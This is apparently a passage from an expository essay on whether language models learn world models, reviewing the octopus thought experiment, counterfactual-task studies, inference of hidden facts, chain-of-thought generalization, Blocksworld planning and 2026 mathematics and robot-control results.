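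In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when the islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

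This argument contains two claims. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut among other objects. The second is that its messages would eventually go wrong, because people keep describing new situations and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as a table of distances between cities shows. Enough distances determine how the cities are arranged on a globe, though the whole arrangement could still be rotated or mirrored. A network that worked out the arrangement could give correct distances for pairs missing from the table, even though nothing in the table connects the word "Paris" to a place.

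Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on Java programs, with no record of what the programs do. They argue that it could not work out a program's output, because nothing in the code shows how to run it. They accept that public code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and they count these tests as partial grounding, a partial link to something outside the text. Ordinary training text contains many such links, since tutorials include the output of their examples and people describe what happened when they tried something. Many newer models also learn from images, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a wider camera. The argument about pure text therefore has limited force against these models.

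Even varied text does not fully determine what a model learns. *Simulators* itself notes that the words before a token severely underdetermine the real process that led to it, and that many "laws of physics" may predict the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues likewise accept that a model could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution if all we know is that it learned to predict. For example, a model has to infer when a text was written, but all its training text comes from the past, so success in training does not show what it will predict for a text dated several years after that data.

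### Familiar tasks with altered rules

One way to test what a language model has learned is to change a task's conditions while keeping its method the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, testing four language models, of which GPT-4 was generally the strongest.

Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, each column counts up to 8 before carrying, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62, because the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure. To check that GPT-4 had registered the base, the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they told GPT-4 to think step by step.

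| Base | Next number | Two-digit addition | Two-digit addition after 16 worked examples | Four-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 98 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 90 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 14.6 |
| 11 | 91 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. That suggests it relied partly on familiarity. But it did far better than guessing in every base, and worked examples removed most of the gap. So GPT-4 could often carry out the general procedure, but did not do so reliably when the researchers only named the base.

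Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it that the language numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy in judging whether four-move chess openings were legal was 87.8%, but fell to 53.6% when the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could still name the new starting squares every time. The pieces moved as before, so a model that tracked the board and applied the rules for each piece should have done about equally well with either setup.

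Wu and colleagues point out that altered tasks may be harder for other reasons. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, for instance, and a musician asked to play a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual one. Their results can also overstate a model's ability, because nobody outside the companies that built the models knew how often the altered conditions appeared in the training text. Models that did well on the normal version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, so Wu and colleagues treat reasoning and recitation as ends of a continuum.

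GPT-4 is several generations old, so we can't infer the limits of current models from these scores. The method remains useful, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes arithmetic in the same bases.

### Finding a hidden fact in scattered examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out a fact that no training example states. They trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

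On a globe, one distance from a known city leaves a circle of possible positions, a second usually leaves two points, and a third normally decides between them. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not just copy the location of a close neighbour, and the distances included added noise. The test questions did not repeat any of the distance statements in the prompt. Averaged over ten trained models, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. It could also use the location to answer questions about what people eat there, giving the right food an average probability of 57%, although the other options came from neighbouring countries.

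The same models did worse at estimating distances to cities less than 2,000 km away. Their average error was 283 km for new cities in the training range and larger for closer ones. The researchers think the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data. A model could apparently identify a place as Paris and still give distances to nearby cities that were inconsistent with this.

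In another task, the hidden fact was the bias of a coin, and each training example showed only the results of flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models often chose the wrong bias when asked directly. But those trained on the 80% coin gave higher probabilities to the 80% answer, and these probabilities were enough to identify the correct coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

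The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The model could write a correct definition for most of the simplest ones, such as x + 14, and work backwards from an output to its input. It struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. To check that it was not just guessing common functions, they compared these answers with its answers about the other names.

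These experiments show that a model can combine evidence from many examples and express the result in a form that never appeared in its additional training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups them with a later finding that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show. However, the hidden facts were all simple and familiar. GPT-3.5 already had information about Paris and addition, and only had to connect a new label to it. Finding an unfamiliar law would be harder. In 2025, language models asked to predict gravitational forces did not even apply a law they could state. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex facts.

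### Does written reasoning fail on unfamiliar problems?

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues note that this gives a model more computation than it has when producing a single token. The steps might also help on unfamiliar problems if each step is familiar and only the combination is new.

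Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, because most studies of existing models cannot rule out that the test problems were in the training data. One operation, f₁, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

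The models' entire output was correct in 100% of cases when the combination of operations was familiar. The rate fell to 0.01% when familiar operations were combined in new ways, and to zero when the problem contained an operation missing from training.

In one test, the training data contained f₁ then f₁, f₁ then f₂, and f₂ then f₁, and the new problem was f₂ then f₂. The correct steps for APPLE are PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models always produced the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong final answer. Every training problem that began with f₂ continued with f₁, so the data were consistent with both the intended rule and a rule that f₁ always follows f₂.

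In another test, the researchers trained models only on f₁ then f₂ and tested them on f₂ then f₁. The two orders always give the same answer. For APPLE, the first goes through NCCYR and the second through PPLEA, but both end at CCYRN. The models got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical bound. Let R_test be the expected error on new problems, R̂_train the average error on n training examples, and B the largest possible error on one problem. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

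R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B·Δ + B √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound holds only if the network was chosen independently of the n examples, because a network that has memorised them could have no error on them and a large error on everything else. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, which no model's error can exceed. The bound therefore allows failure on unfamiliar problems, but it can't predict failure because it is only an upper limit.

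The experiments are better evidence, but the models had learned only a few combinations of two operations and had to guess the missing one, like filling in the fourth cell of a two-by-two table from the other three. Large language models see a huge number of operations in many combinations, which excludes many more wrong rules. The small models also quickly learned the new combination after further training on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples used it.

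Zhao and colleagues report that the performance of existing models with up to 14 billion parameters also depended on similarity to the training data. But they cite research in which written steps partly improved performance on unfamiliar problems, especially those that need long reasoning, and models generalised reliably when old and new problems shared an underlying structure. Written reasoning evidently does not remove the ambiguity in a narrow set of training examples, and how far it generalises beyond a broad set has to be measured case by case.

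### Planning with more blocks

A June 2026 study of planning varied the training data more systematically. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. The arm can pick up a block only if it is holding nothing and the block has nothing on top. These rules are the same for any number of blocks, so a planner that has learned them should recognise valid actions in larger problems.

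In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model with nine billion parameters, on plans for rearranging three to five blocks. The training data contained equal numbers of three kinds of plans. Optimal plans came from a conventional planning program and reached a goal efficiently. Random walks consisted of valid actions chosen at random, and the arrangement each walk ended in became its goal. Because these walks often undid their own moves, the third kind consisted of random walks that never returned to an earlier arrangement.

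After training, all the models solved nearly every new problem with three to five blocks. To test whether they had learned which actions are valid, the researchers stopped each plan at a random point and listed every possible next action. A model passed if it gave every valid action a higher average log probability per token than every invalid one. They then tested the models on problems with six to ten blocks. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

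| Training plans | Ranked all valid actions first (3–5 blocks) | Reached the goal (6 blocks) | Reached the goal (10 blocks) | Used only valid actions (6 blocks) | Used only valid actions (10 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 58 |
| Random walks without repeats | 36 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 4 |
| Optimal | 9 | 59 | 6 | 64 | 10 |

On familiar problem sizes, the models trained on ordinary random walks seemed to have learned the rules best. On larger problems, however, their probabilities no longer separated valid actions from invalid ones, and they never reached a goal. Models trained on walks without repeats separated them about as well as before. The models trained on optimal plans did poorly on this measure at every size, yet they reached goals about as often as those trained on walks without repeats. (Their results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation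 of 27 percentage points for goals with six blocks.)

Part of the difference on familiar sizes arises because the test penalizes models for giving valid actions a low probability. Optimal plans rarely contain pointless moves, and walks without repeats never return to an earlier arrangement, even though the rules allow both. A model trained on either kind of plan learns to give some of these valid moves a low probability. The Othello network trained on tournament games lost points for the same reason.

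The high share of valid plans after random-walk training is also less impressive than it looks, because a model can avoid invalid actions without making progress, and a shorter plan has fewer chances to include an invalid action.

Linear probes on the internal activations of every model could tell valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly. The models therefore contained information that their output probabilities did not reflect. The probes remained accurate on larger problems, but this did not guarantee that the model would solve them. Emami and colleagues also probed the models trained on random walks for the arrangement of the blocks. These probes could detect whether the arm was empty, but not reliably which block was on top of which. The researchers did not alter the activations, so they cannot say whether the models use any of this information to plan.

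### Mathematics and robot control in 2026

In 2026, models solved problems much harder than any in these controlled tests. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model cannot have recalled this proof from its training data, because nobody had found one before. Even if every step used a known method, the combination was new, and the small models trained on strings of letters failed on this kind of novelty.

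In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. A change this large in 14 months is a good reason not to infer lasting limits from the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Mathematics, however, is a favourable case for learning constraints. Its rules are exact and have no exceptions, and a valid proof stays valid when conditions change. Many answers can be checked, so developers can train models on the results of their own attempts. A model can also try unsound ideas and discard them before it presents a correct proof. In weather or chemistry, by contrast, nobody has a complete list of the rules, and a prediction for conditions that have never occurred cannot be checked in advance.

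Robot control is closer to the skill the octopus lacked, because the model has to connect words with objects and movements. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. General-purpose language models can therefore use what they have learned to act as well as to write. The result does not refute Bender and Koller's claim about systems trained purely on text, since the leading models have had other kinds of training.

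The score also doesn't show which physical constraints the model has learned. A robot may drop an object because its controller estimates the weight or the position incorrectly. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing only the weight and checking whether the robot adjusts its grip. The theorems on general agents also assume much broader competence than success on ten tasks demonstrates.

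As with commercial video generators, outsiders often cannot tell whether a problem is out-of-distribution for the leading language models, because developers do not disclose the training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's training may have included many simulations similar to the robot one, or none. Emami and colleagues used an open model, Gemma 2, but they controlled only its additional training, and the vast amount of text and code in its original training may have included Blocksworld problems. Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by inventing new rules after a model's release. The training data cannot contain those exact rules, but it may contain very similar ones.
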